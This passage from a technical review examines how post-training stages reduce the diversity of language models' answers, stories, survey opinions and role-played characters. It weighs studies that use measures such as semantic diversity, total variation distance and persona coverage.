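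which is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. With 16 answers there are 120 pairs. $D$ is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and near 1 when the answers have little to do with each other. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11.

On the story task, the Think model used more varied phrases than the base model but told more similar stories. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This difference between the measures may explain some of the disagreement between studies that count words and studies that compare meanings.

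The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT appears to have caused nearly all the narrowing in the Think line, while both SFT and DPO appear to have contributed in the Instruct line. But the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's already narrowed checkpoint, so the 38 points don't measure how the Instruct line's broader SFT data would have affected a fresh base model.

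The averages also don't separate out the tasks most relevant to characters. The next table gives $D$ along the path that the Instruct model actually took, for PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, and for WritingPrompts, which asks for stories.

| Checkpoint | PRISM | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| After the Think line's SFT | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| After the Instruct line's own SFT | 0.14 | 0.28 |
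| After DPO | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| After RL (finished Instruct model) | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, range of six versions | 0.37–0.40 | 0.52–0.55 |

On both tasks, the first round of SFT removed more than all later stages combined. In the Instruct line, DPO had its largest effects on other tasks, summarizing news and predicting a program's output.

A second measure makes it less clear that the PRISM figures show a loss of opinions. The researchers ran pairs of answers through a classifier that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. A score of 0 means the answers all imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, the Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. So the Think model's answers had become very similar in overall content but still contradicted each other almost as much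 as the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects real differences of opinion or incoherence. The measure is also crude, because it compares first sentences with first sentences, second with second and so on, which makes little sense if the two answers are organised differently.

Both finished models wrote stories that were more alike than the base model's, but GPT-4.1 mini, which judged them, preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The six RL-Zero models' stories remained as varied as the base model's and won about half their comparisons, which isn't surprising because those models had received no reward for storytelling.

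### Fewer errors or fewer ways of being right

Some of the variety lost in post-training had no value. For example, diversity falls if a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a sum and a post-trained model gives the right one every time. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They calculated $D$ once for all 16 answers and again for only the correct ones.

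The share of lost diversity that came from dropping wrong answers varied a great deal between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the base model's diversity was 0.41 over all answers and 0.12 among correct ones, while the Think model scored 0.12 and 0.11. Nearly all of the apparent loss there came from dropping programs that didn't work. Among correct answers, between 57% and 64% of the loss remained on three sets of mathematics problems, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

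Those formatting instructions allow many kinds of content, so they are the closest of the six to open-ended writing. The results on them suggest that narrowing is more serious where there are many good answers. But stories and questions about values have no answer key, so nobody can apply the same correction to them. A base model given a PRISM question may well continue with an unrelated question or forum chatter, which would raise its diversity without representing anyone's values. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the finished models' PRISM answers over 90% of the time, so the base model's were often poor. Some of the fall from 0.41 to 0.09 must come from these poor answers, but the study can't show how much.

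The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering, known as chain of thought, was narrowing the Think model's answers. They inserted an empty block where the reasoning would go, so that the model had to answer at once. Diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.10 on PRISM and from 0.20 to 0.25 on stories. Accuracy dropped sharply on the harder mathematics and programming tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that switching off the reasoning can't undo it.

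The paper's data support this for stories and values, but its claim that variety never recovered on any task is too strong. Its detailed results show large increases on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also got worse, beating a human reference 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so the recovered variety may have been mostly error. The researchers tried only one change to how the model generates text, an empty reasoning block, and did not ask it for different authors or opinions. A prompt that names a speaker might still produce more variety.

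### Reinforcement learning on a mixture of formats

The RL-Zero result suggests that RL with verifiable rewards has a mild effect, but *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in an experiment that controlled all the pretraining data. The researchers pretrained small models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text that included three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. Two used different styles of computer code and one used ordinary prose. The pretrained models could answer in any of the three formats, which makes the formats a simple stand-in for voices. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems using RL with verifiable rewards.

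Within one pass through the problems during RL, a 150-million-parameter model answered almost only in one of the code formats, usually the one in which the pretrained model had been most accurate. One model began with 62% of its answers in the first code format and 28% in the second, but ended up using the second. The researchers then doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining. The new model started with similar shares and was still more accurate in the second format, but after RL it used the first, and its accuracy fell. With the same mixture of data, a larger model ended up using prose, which had been its rarest format.

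The formula for the ideal optimum doesn't predict this, since under it equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. More likely, one kind of answer took an early lead that then grew, as in the runs where GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded the answers 1 and 2 equally. Raising the KL penalty tenfold preserved some prose answers in the 150-million-parameter model, with about the same final accuracy.

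One reason Olmo 3 kept 93% of its diversity may be that RL taught it little, which left little opportunity for its range to narrow. On the same school mathematics benchmark, the base model answered 56% of questions correctly on its first attempt, and the RL-Zero versions answered 50% to 61% correctly. The finished Think model reached 93%.

One RL-Zero version did change substantially. After a longer run with programming rewards, its success rate on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, though part of this gain may come from learning how to format an answer. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's, with a diversity of 0.07 against 0.12, which agrees with *Echo Chamber*. On PRISM and on stories, however, its diversity was 0.39 and 0.54, almost the same as the base model's. In this case, RL seems to have reduced variety in the programs it rewarded but not in other writing. This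 is the most encouraging result here for teaching a model to program while preserving its range of human writing, but it comes from a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model, and far longer training might reduce variety in other writing too.

### Which stage is to blame

Earlier researchers disagreed about which stage of post-training narrows a model's output. Karouzos and colleagues cite work in which researchers attributed the narrowing to DPO for stories, to the reward step for creative writing generally, and to SFT for solutions to reasoning problems. Each finding could be correct for the models studied, because a stage's effect depends on its data and on how much variety the previous stage left.

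The task also mattered in the games that West and Potts had their models play. In one, the model picks a hiding place and an opponent, who can see its probabilities, searches the most likely spot. A perfectly unpredictable player would have a net score (the percentage of wins minus losses) of about 71. The 70B base model scored 51. Three post-trained versions of it, from successive stages of a recipe called Tulu 3, scored lower: 6 after SFT, −30 after DPO and −34 after RL. SFT lowered the score the most. In rock paper scissors against a similar opponent, the same four models scored −15, −21, −34 and −34, so DPO lowered the score about twice as much as SFT. RL changed little in either game.

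The evidence for lost variety is strongest for SFT on text from a narrow set of sources, usually other models. This kind of SFT caused the largest loss of variety in Olmo 3, including most of the loss on stories and contested questions, and text-davinci-002 apparently collapsed after SFT alone. DPO also removes a good deal of variety if any remains after SFT. RL with verifiable rewards has reduced variety in general writing the least, although it can eliminate alternatives within the task it trains.

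SFT may look worse than DPO partly because developers run it first, when the model has the most variety to lose. None of these studies applied the same preference data directly to the base model, or changed the order of the stages while holding the data constant. The Think and Instruct lines had very different losses at each stage but finished within four points of each other, which suggests that the final level doesn't depend much on how the loss is spread across stages. If that holds for other models, broader SFT data would delay the loss without preventing it.

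### Similar answers and missing characters

Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measures capture how far a model's answers spread out, not whose perspectives the answers represent. For example, one model might answer the question about paying farmers for wild field edges in the voices of sixteen sceptical farmers, who complain about late payments, changing rules and thistles. Another might give eight short arguments in favour and eight against, all in the same polite format. The first model could easily score higher on semantic diversity even though it expresses only one side, because its answers mention more different things and because two sentences that differ by a "not" often get very similar vectors.

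The prompts also limit the conclusions. In the Olmo 3 study, no prompt asked for a particular author or point of view, so the results describe default collapse. They don't show whether the model could still write as every farmer on request or has lost that ability. The style benchmark comes closer to testing steerability, because it gives the model a sample of someone's writing and asks for more in the same style. There too, a post-trained model did worse than its base. But imitating someone's prose is a different skill from answering a new question as that person would. To test the second skill, researchers need to know what the person would have said. Collections of text rarely record this, whereas opinion surveys pair people's answers with their age, party and income.

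## Opinions compared with human surveys

Opinion surveys let researchers compare the variety in a model's answers with the variety in people's. Pollsters ask thousands of people the same question and report what share of the public, and often of groups such as Republicans or pensioners, chose each option. If a model answers the question a hundred times, its answers should split in roughly the same way.

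### Measuring the gap

Suppose a survey asks whether the state should pay farmers to leave field edges wild. Of the people who answer, 40% strongly support the idea, 30% somewhat support it, 20% somewhat oppose it and 10% strongly oppose it. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps between the human shares and the model's shares, then halves the result:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(H, M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i) - M(i)|.$$

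Here $H(i)$ is the share of people who choose option $i$, and $M(i)$ is the share of the model's answers that are option $i$. TVD is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the shares to match. It is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the people and the model never choose the same option.

A confident model might split its answers 70/20/5/5. The gaps from the human split are 30, 10, 15 and 5 percentage points, which gives a TVD of 0.30. A model that picked options at random would split its answers evenly and have a TVD of only 0.20, even though the confident model gave the most weight to the most popular answer. A fairly low TVD is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about public opinion, unless it is lower than the TVD of a uniform guess.

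TVD also ignores the order of the options, so mistaking strong support for mild support counts the same as mistaking it for strong opposition. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how many places along the scale the answers must move, on average, to match the human shares. In the example, it is 0.55 for the confident model and 0.50 for the uniform guess.

### An early comparison and its critics

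Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, introduced a method that many later studies copied. They gave 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer's letter as the next token, and compared these with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

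OpenAI's models trained on human feedback matched the public's opinions less closely than its base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model which group to speak for usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly.

One odd result complicates what looks like good evidence of narrowing. In the published scores by income and political ideology, ada, OpenAI's smallest base model, was closer to every group than any other model was. It was also the exception to the finding that models move closer to a group when told to speak for it. Its closeness to every group may therefore not mean that it represents any group's opinions.

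Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offered an explanation. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, while most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But a base model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions. The models were responding largely to the labels and order of the options, and tended strongly to favour whichever was labelled A.

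To remove this bias, the researchers put the options in many different orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers then became almost uniform, regardless of the question or the model's size. Uniform answers most resemble those of groups whose opinions are most evenly split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in several surveys, including the one that Santurkar and colleagues had used. People with low incomes and people with moderate views, whom the base models had seemed to represent best, gave the most even answers in their categories. People over 65, whom all the models had represented poorly, gave the least even answers of any age group. So the base models may have looked more human only because random answers score well on questions that divide people.

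This is a serious problem for any study that relies on the probabilities of answer letters, but less of a problem for the idea that base models hold a range of opinions. If a model always picks A, averaging over all orders of the options makes its answers exactly uniform, since each option appears under A equally often. Uniform answers can therefore mean that the model is not processing the options properly, and it might still express distinct opinions in its own words. Post-trained models also did poorly on this test. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, gave answers closer to it than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

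### Emulation and estimation

Grief-Albert and colleagues had the models reply in free text instead of with answer letters. Their August 2026 study separates two tasks that earlier work had often mixed. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time, and the researchers add up its answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option.

The comparison used 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey and three matched pairs of models: Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. One of the seven conditions specified no group, and the others specified Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

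For emulation, each model answered each question 100 times in each condition. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already mentioned, for example, being a Democrat. The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. Another language model then assigned each reply to one of the four options or marked it unusable. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 74% of 200 sampled replies.

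The table gives the average error over the seven conditions, with lower numbers being better.

| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
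| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

At emulation, the base model did better than its post-trained version in every pair and condition. Measured by total variation distance (TVD), the post-trained models did worse than a uniform guess in all 21 combinations of model and condition. The researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety, but these models' replies were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, measured by shared two-word sequences. At estimation, the post-trained version did better in the two larger pairs, and the two 7B models did about equally well.

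Some of the gap in emulation may come from the instructions. The post-trained models had to give the response that a person with a certain attribute would give, which could reasonably mean the most likely response. If 55% of Republicans agree with a statement, "agree" is the best guess for each of them, so a model giving its best guess would answer "agree" every time. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), conventional statistical models trained to predict people's survey answers also produced too little variety, which lends some support to this explanation. The base models also had an easier test, because the analysis excluded their unusable replies, which made up 13% to 21% of the total.

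### Whether the base models were guessing

If the base models answered at random, they should do about as well as the uniform guess. They beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons by TVD, which is about what random answering would produce, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance. Even when they got the exact shares wrong, their answers tended to fall close to the right place on the scale. However, a model can often beat the uniform guess on Wasserstein distance just by favouring moderate options over extreme ones, so the second result is weaker evidence than it seems.

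The results for particular groups are more informative. In this survey, very conservative people's answers were spread most evenly across the options, and very liberal people's least evenly. A model that guessed uniformly would therefore match conservatives much better than liberals. The table shows the TVD for each group.

| Model | Very conservative | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.235 | 0.343 |
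| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.284 | 0.273 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.270 | 0.253 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.284 | 0.281 |

All three base models matched the very liberal group slightly better, the opposite of what uniform guessing predicts. However, a fixed lean towards liberal answers could produce this result even if the group in the prompt had no effect on the models' answers.

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested whether the models reproduced the differences between the six groups. For each of the 15 pairs of groups, they measured how far apart the two groups were in the survey and in the model's answers. A high correlation between these distances means that groups that differ more in the survey also differ more in the model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.61 for the base models, and 0.54, 0.35 and 0.59 for their post-trained versions. Uniform guessing would give a correlation near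 zero, so the base models captured some of the real pattern of differences. Post-training lowered the correlation in two of the models but hardly changed it in the 32B model.

Post-training clearly changed the size of the differences between groups. These differences were about 70% of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained models. Chance may account for part of the 70%. Two batches of 80 random answers to a four-option question have an average total variation distance of about 0.11 even when both come from the same uniform distribution, so the base models may shrink the true differences more than the 70% figure suggests.

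These findings weaken the objection but don't eliminate it. The base models' free-text answers contain real information about who believes what, mixed with much noise. When Grief-Albert and colleagues went back to letter probabilities as a check, the 14B Qwen base model fell to about the level of the uniform guess, so the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified still affects recent models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) likewise reports that base models responded erratically and gave many more invalid answers than instruction-tuned ones, while the tuned models varied less than people do. Some of a base model's extra variety is error that doesn't reflect the opinions of any population.

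### Why narrow groups look far apart

A model with less variety can still exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support some policy, so that the two groups have a TVD of 0.20. If a model makes every Democrat give the typical Democrat's answer and every Republican the typical Republican's, all its Democrats support the policy and all its Republicans oppose it, and the TVD rises to 1. The model follows the instruction to speak for a group but replaces the group with one typical member, which is default collapse at the level of the group.

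Other studies also find that post-trained models exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four such models the demographic details of real respondents and asked for each person's answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times its real size for an American survey and 2.5 times for an international one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 exaggerated less.

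The problem persists in newer systems. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tests GPT-6.1-Sol and two smaller open models, and finds that party explains 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it does in people's. Instructing the models to be diverse does not fix this. Neither study includes base models, so they can't show that post-training caused the exaggeration.

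Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested one model at four stages of training: the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, then the Tulu 3 version after each of SFT, DPO and RL. The model received short profiles of real people from 12 countries and answered World Values Survey questions as each person. The next table gives the standard deviation of the model's answers as a multiple of the human one, so 1 means the spread is equal. The five Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

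| Checkpoint | All countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After RL | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

SFT halved the spread, and the later stages hardly changed it, much as in Olmo 3. The base model showed no gap between Western and other countries, but after SFT its answers for people in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia had lost far more variety than its answers for Westerners. The share of individual answers that the model predicted correctly rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%.

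The base model was right about half the time, whereas a random guess on the questions' 4- or 10-point scales would be right at most a quarter of the time. This is evidence against guessing, which was a concern here too because the model's answers varied more than people's. Its answers also had the lowest Wasserstein distance from the human ones of all 16 models in the study. The main weakness is that the test used only six questions.

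### Where people agree and where they disagree

The economic questions in the Pew survey mostly divided people. On questions where most people agree, a confident model should do better. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this with 20 datasets that range from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models and scored each against the uniform guess:

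$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people}, \text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{people}, \text{uniform guess})}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100 and the uniform guess scores 0. The confident model in the field-edge example would score −50. In practice, the benchmark divides by the uniform guess's average TVD over the whole dataset, because the guess's TVD on a single question is 0 when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, Olmo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below 0.

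Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the options are equally popular. A split of 55/25/15/5 has a normalised entropy of 0.80, and the 40/30/20/10 split has 0.92. The researchers sorted questions by this measure and calculated how much higher the instruction-tuned model scored than its base model in 13 matched pairs. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. This gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and tuning lowered the score on the most divided questions.

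Uniform guessing would produce the same slope, so this result may not mean that base models understand disagreement better. A uniform guess is nearly right when people split evenly and badly wrong when they agree, so it too would beat a confident model only on divided questions. This is a real concern because the base models answered through letter probabilities, and some barely beat the uniform guess overall. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 1.2. The safer conclusion is that instruction-tuned models are too confident about divided questions, since they do worse on them than even models that may be doing little more than guessing.

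The two kinds of model also answered differently. Hu and colleagues scored base models on their letter probabilities, which is a kind of emulation, but had tuned models state percentages. They did this because tuned models did far worse with letter probabilities, often scoring well below zero. The study therefore compares each kind of model at its best, and probably understates how much post-training harms emulation.

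They also tried to separate the causes with a mediation analysis, which split the effect of tuning into a part that works through the entropy of the model's answers and a part that doesn't. Tuning reduced entropy, which lowered scores by 1.74 points on average. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better instruction-following. The net gain was 4.72 points.

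These numbers fit the idea that post-training makes a model's answers both better informed and too narrow. But every tuned model also switched from letter probabilities to stated percentages, so the analysis can't separate how much of the 6.46-point improvement came from post-training and how much came from the change in how the questions were asked.

Tuning does not always raise the score, either. Hu and colleagues tested the Olmo 2 models after successive training stages, and all of them scored lower after SFT than before it. DPO then raised the 32B model to 19.8, above its base, but the 7B model kept falling and finished at −21.4, compared with 2.6 for its base.

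### Opinions a model can describe but does not voice

In the emulation study, the post-trained Olmo 3 32B had a TVD of 0.43 when it answered as individuals and 0.19 when it stated the percentages. Because the weights were the same in both tests, the model must hold information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers don't reflect.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already found this gap in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked models to flip a biased coin and told them the exact probability of heads, so ignorance could not explain any errors. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were still badly off. The models came much closer when they stated the probability or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

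Opinion questions gave similar results. GPT-4's average TVD was 0.55 when the researchers used its token probabilities, worse than the 0.36 of a uniform guess. The TVD fell to 0.28 when GPT-4 wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and to 0.23 when it gave the percentages. A sequence probably helps because the model can balance new answers against earlier ones, as the post-trained models did when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply.

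The gap also appears on a question where the Assistant has a firm view. Ziaei asked models to answer, as each respondent, whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o answered 1 for every person in every country, while real respondents averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. Most developers would want the Assistant to answer 1 when speaking for itself, but it failed at this task by also answering 1 for people who disagree. When GPT-4o instead stated how the answers would be distributed, and a program drew answers from that distribution, the answers varied again, but accuracy on individuals fell by 12 percentage points.

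Fine-tuning on human behaviour can produce the reverse pattern. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), it ranked second among the models when researchers sampled its answers one by one, but last when it had to state the distribution. Most general-purpose models did better at stating the distribution. Since training can improve either ability without the other, poor emulation is weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge of what people think.

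That knowledge has gaps. When the best models in the *SIMBENCH* tests, all post-trained, stated how people would answer questionnaires about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies, they often did worse than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Developers train the Assistant not to have these traits, so post-training may have distorted the models' picture of people who have them. But Hu and colleagues do not report the base models' results on these questionnaires, which may have been just as bad.

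Knowing how many people hold a view is also easier than speaking as one of them. A model could learn the percentages from newspaper reports of polls without being able to reproduce the reasoning or voice of anyone who took part. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers and GPT-4 to estimate the opinions of various American groups, GPT-4 was more accurate, with an average TVD of 0.20 against the workers' 0.25. Accurate percentages are therefore evidence that a model still knows about the sceptical farmers, but they don't show that it could write a convincing letter from one of them.

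## Characters assigned by instruction

The fairest way to test a model's range of characters is to ask it to play particular ones. Developers may want the Assistant to answer by default, but a model that is told to be a sceptical farmer and still gives the Assistant's opinions has failed to do what the user asked.

Checking each portrayal against its description isn't enough, because a thousand portrayed farmers could all fit their descriptions and still be far more alike than real farmers are, or differ in ways that real farmers don't.

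### Why base models are hard to include

A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. If a researcher writes "You are a retired dairy farmer. Do you agree with the following statement?", the model may continue with five more statements, as if it were writing the questionnaire.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether models answered related questions on personality tests consistently. Scores are close to 1 when the answers agree, for example when a test-taker claims to be both talkative and outgoing, and negative when the answers tend to conflict. An instruction-tuned version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model typically scored in the mid to high 0.90s, while the base version scored between −0.55 and 0.67, depending on the trait. Larger instruction-tuned models were more consistent than smaller ones, but larger base models were not.

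This is good evidence that post-training adds something. A user can ask a post-trained model for a character in one sentence and get a coherent set of answers, which a base model often can't provide. So a base model's failure to play the farmer on request is only weak evidence that it can't write as him.

Base models do better when the prompt shows them a speaker instead of describing one. Kang and colleagues had seven matched pairs of base and post-trained models write the next turn of a human speaker in conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-based dialogues. The base models received only the conversation, while the post-trained models also received an instruction to continue as the user. The researchers compared the models' turns with the human ones using MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit and two sets of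 chatbot logs, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

In a travel-planning task, the post-trained models followed their assigned descriptions too closely, reciting preferences that a person would have revealed gradually. The speaker had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other person opened by asking how they were, the human and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the other person. The post-trained model said it was doing well and immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Across the task, post-trained models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

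The base and post-trained models received different prompts, so these results don't isolate the effect of post-training. But any single prompt format would favour one kind of model, and most researchers who study assigned characters leave base models out.

### A population of 1,144 characters

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could play a varied population. They wrote profiles with 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, occupation, hobbies, criminal record and personality traits. After removing impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, they had 1,144 profiles. Eight models played every profile in three tasks: a 44-question personality test, 131 moral dilemmas and a written self-introduction. The researchers compared the models' personality test results with those of 2,058 American respondents.

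Each person's or character's 44 answers make one point in a space with 44 dimensions. The researchers measured three properties of the resulting cloud of points:

- **Coverage** is how much of the human range the model reaches. Around each human point, the researchers drew a sphere just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one of the model's characters.
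- **Uniformity** is how evenly the points spread out. The score is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the points form tight clumps with empty space between them.
- **Complexity** is the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. If one trait determined every answer, the points would lie along a line and the complexity would be 1.

The table also shows fidelity, the rank correlation between a trait's level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and the character's score on that trait. The last column is the gap in scores between characters with high and low levels of a trait, divided by the typical spread within each group.

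| Model | Coverage | Uniformity score | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
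| HER 32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models produced clumpier and simpler populations than the human one. As the number of characters increased from 50 to 1,100, coverage rose slowly but stayed well below the human level.

The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, shows why one measure of variety isn't enough. Its characters were the most evenly spread and the most complex, but they hardly overlapped with the human range and often didn't match their profiles. Each character also wrote three self-introductions. For this model, only 17% of the variation in style came from differences between characters, and the rest came from differences between attempts at the same character, so most of its apparent variety was noise.

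The coverage scores are less certain than they seem, because real people with these 1,144 profiles might not reach a coverage of 1 either. The researchers combined attributes to make the test demanding, not to copy the American population. The clumping is stronger evidence, because when Qwen3 32B played the 2,058 respondents from their profiles, its answers still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, while the respondents' own answers spread evenly.

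### Faithful characters with exaggerated differences

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 also had a high–low gap above 6. The models kept extraverts more outgoing than introverts mainly by pushing both to the ends of the scale. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues note that differences between human groups are usually 0.1 to 0.5, and that psychologists would call a gap of 2 huge.

That comparison is too harsh, because those human groups are not sorted by the trait itself. If people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve, the gap between the top third and the bottom third is about 4.1 without any exaggeration. Qwen3 4B's gap of 4.2 is close to that. Qwen3 32B's gap of 13.7 is more than three times as large, so the most faithful models do exaggerate.

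Post-trained models also exaggerated political differences in opinion surveys, but in the moral dilemmas here, a character's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. On 17 of the 131 dilemmas, Qwen3 4B gave the same answer for all 1,144 characters. The models seem to exaggerate an attribute when the question is plainly about it and neglect it when the connection is less obvious. In the self-introductions, characters stated their gender 89% of the time and their country 86% of the time, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. The researchers counted keywords, so they would have missed a character who revealed his class by describing his street.

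Training a model specifically for role-play did not fix this. CoSER-Llama 8B is Llama 3.1 8B further fine-tuned on dialogue from literary characters. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after the extra training, and fidelity also fell. In a second series, coverage dropped from 0.64 in Qwen3 32B to 0.56 after similar fine-tuning and 0.38 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The middle model is the researchers' own approximation of an intermediate stage, so the last two figures don't come from one continuous training run.

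CoSER-Llama chose the neutral option for 84% of its answers to the personality test, which is enough to make its coverage very low. On the moral dilemmas, it used a wider range of answers than any other model, including the Llama model it came from. The literary training may have made it bad at questionnaires while leaving it able to express different characters elsewhere, so the personality test doesn't show that the training destroyed two thirds of Llama's characters.

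The study shows that post-trained models play a population badly, and that more training on role-play can make this worse on some tasks. But all eight models had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether that original training caused the problem, as Xiao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

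### Richer profiles in matched pairs

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) did include base models. They started with profiles that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background one at a time. More detail should make characters easier to tell apart. To check, they had each character answer questions about topics such as advertising and lifestyle, and recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it writes. They averaged the final layer's hidden states into one vector per character and measured the average distance between these vectors.

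| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
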